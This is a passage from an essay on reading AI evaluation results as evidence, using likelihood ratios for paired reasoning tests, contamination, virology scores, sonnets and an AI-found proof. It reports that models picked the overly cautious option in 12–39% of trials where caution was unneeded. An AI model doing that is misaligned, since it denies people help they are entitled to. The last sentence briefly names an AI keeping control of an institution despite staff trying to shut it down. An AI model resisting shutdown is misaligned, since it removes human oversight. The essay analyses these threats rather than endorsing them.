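A right answer can also be misleading. A model might answer "drive" because it accounts for the fact that the car must be at the car wash, or because it nearly always recommends driving. If both kinds of model answer "drive" 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the answer provides no evidence about which kind it is. Li and colleagues therefore paired every scenario with one in which a small change removed the requirement. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk.

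All ten models did worse on this paired test than one would expect from their correct answers to the original questions. When the requirement was absent, they chose the more cautious option in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for people. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the questions where the requirement applied, but fell to fourth place when the paired questions without it were included.

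Exam scores have a similar problem. In *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax law, Gemini 3 Pro got about 95% of one set of questions right, but its measured contamination was about 90%, which suggests that much of the test had been in its training data. GPT-4.1 scored 86% with contamination of about 30%. Gemini 3 Pro is also a newer and stronger model, so we can't tell from these figures how much of its lead came from memory.

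For some dangers, it hardly matters whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out, because an attacker can use it either way. It matters more whether a system far from dangerous capability would have got the same score. Expert-level scores on virology questions had become common among open models by 2026. Suppose that 95% of systems near dangerous capability and 70% of those far from it reach that level. A high score then raises the estimated probability that a system is near from 30% to only 37%, even though the questions are about a dangerous subject.

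An impressive poem is even weaker evidence. If 95% of systems close to dangerous capability and 90% of those far from it can write a good sonnet when somebody picks the best of several drafts, seeing one raises the estimated probability that a system is close from 30% to 31%. Readers who are alarmed by a beautiful sonnet or reassured by a clumsy one are giving a single poem too much weight.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI in November 2026 can't have been memorised, because no earlier proof existed. It is very strong evidence of mathematical ability, but its likelihood ratio depends on which dangerous capability is being estimated. The ratio might be well above 1 for finding subtle flaws in cryptography, which is largely mathematics, and much closer to 1 for keeping control of an institution whose staff are trying to shut the system down.
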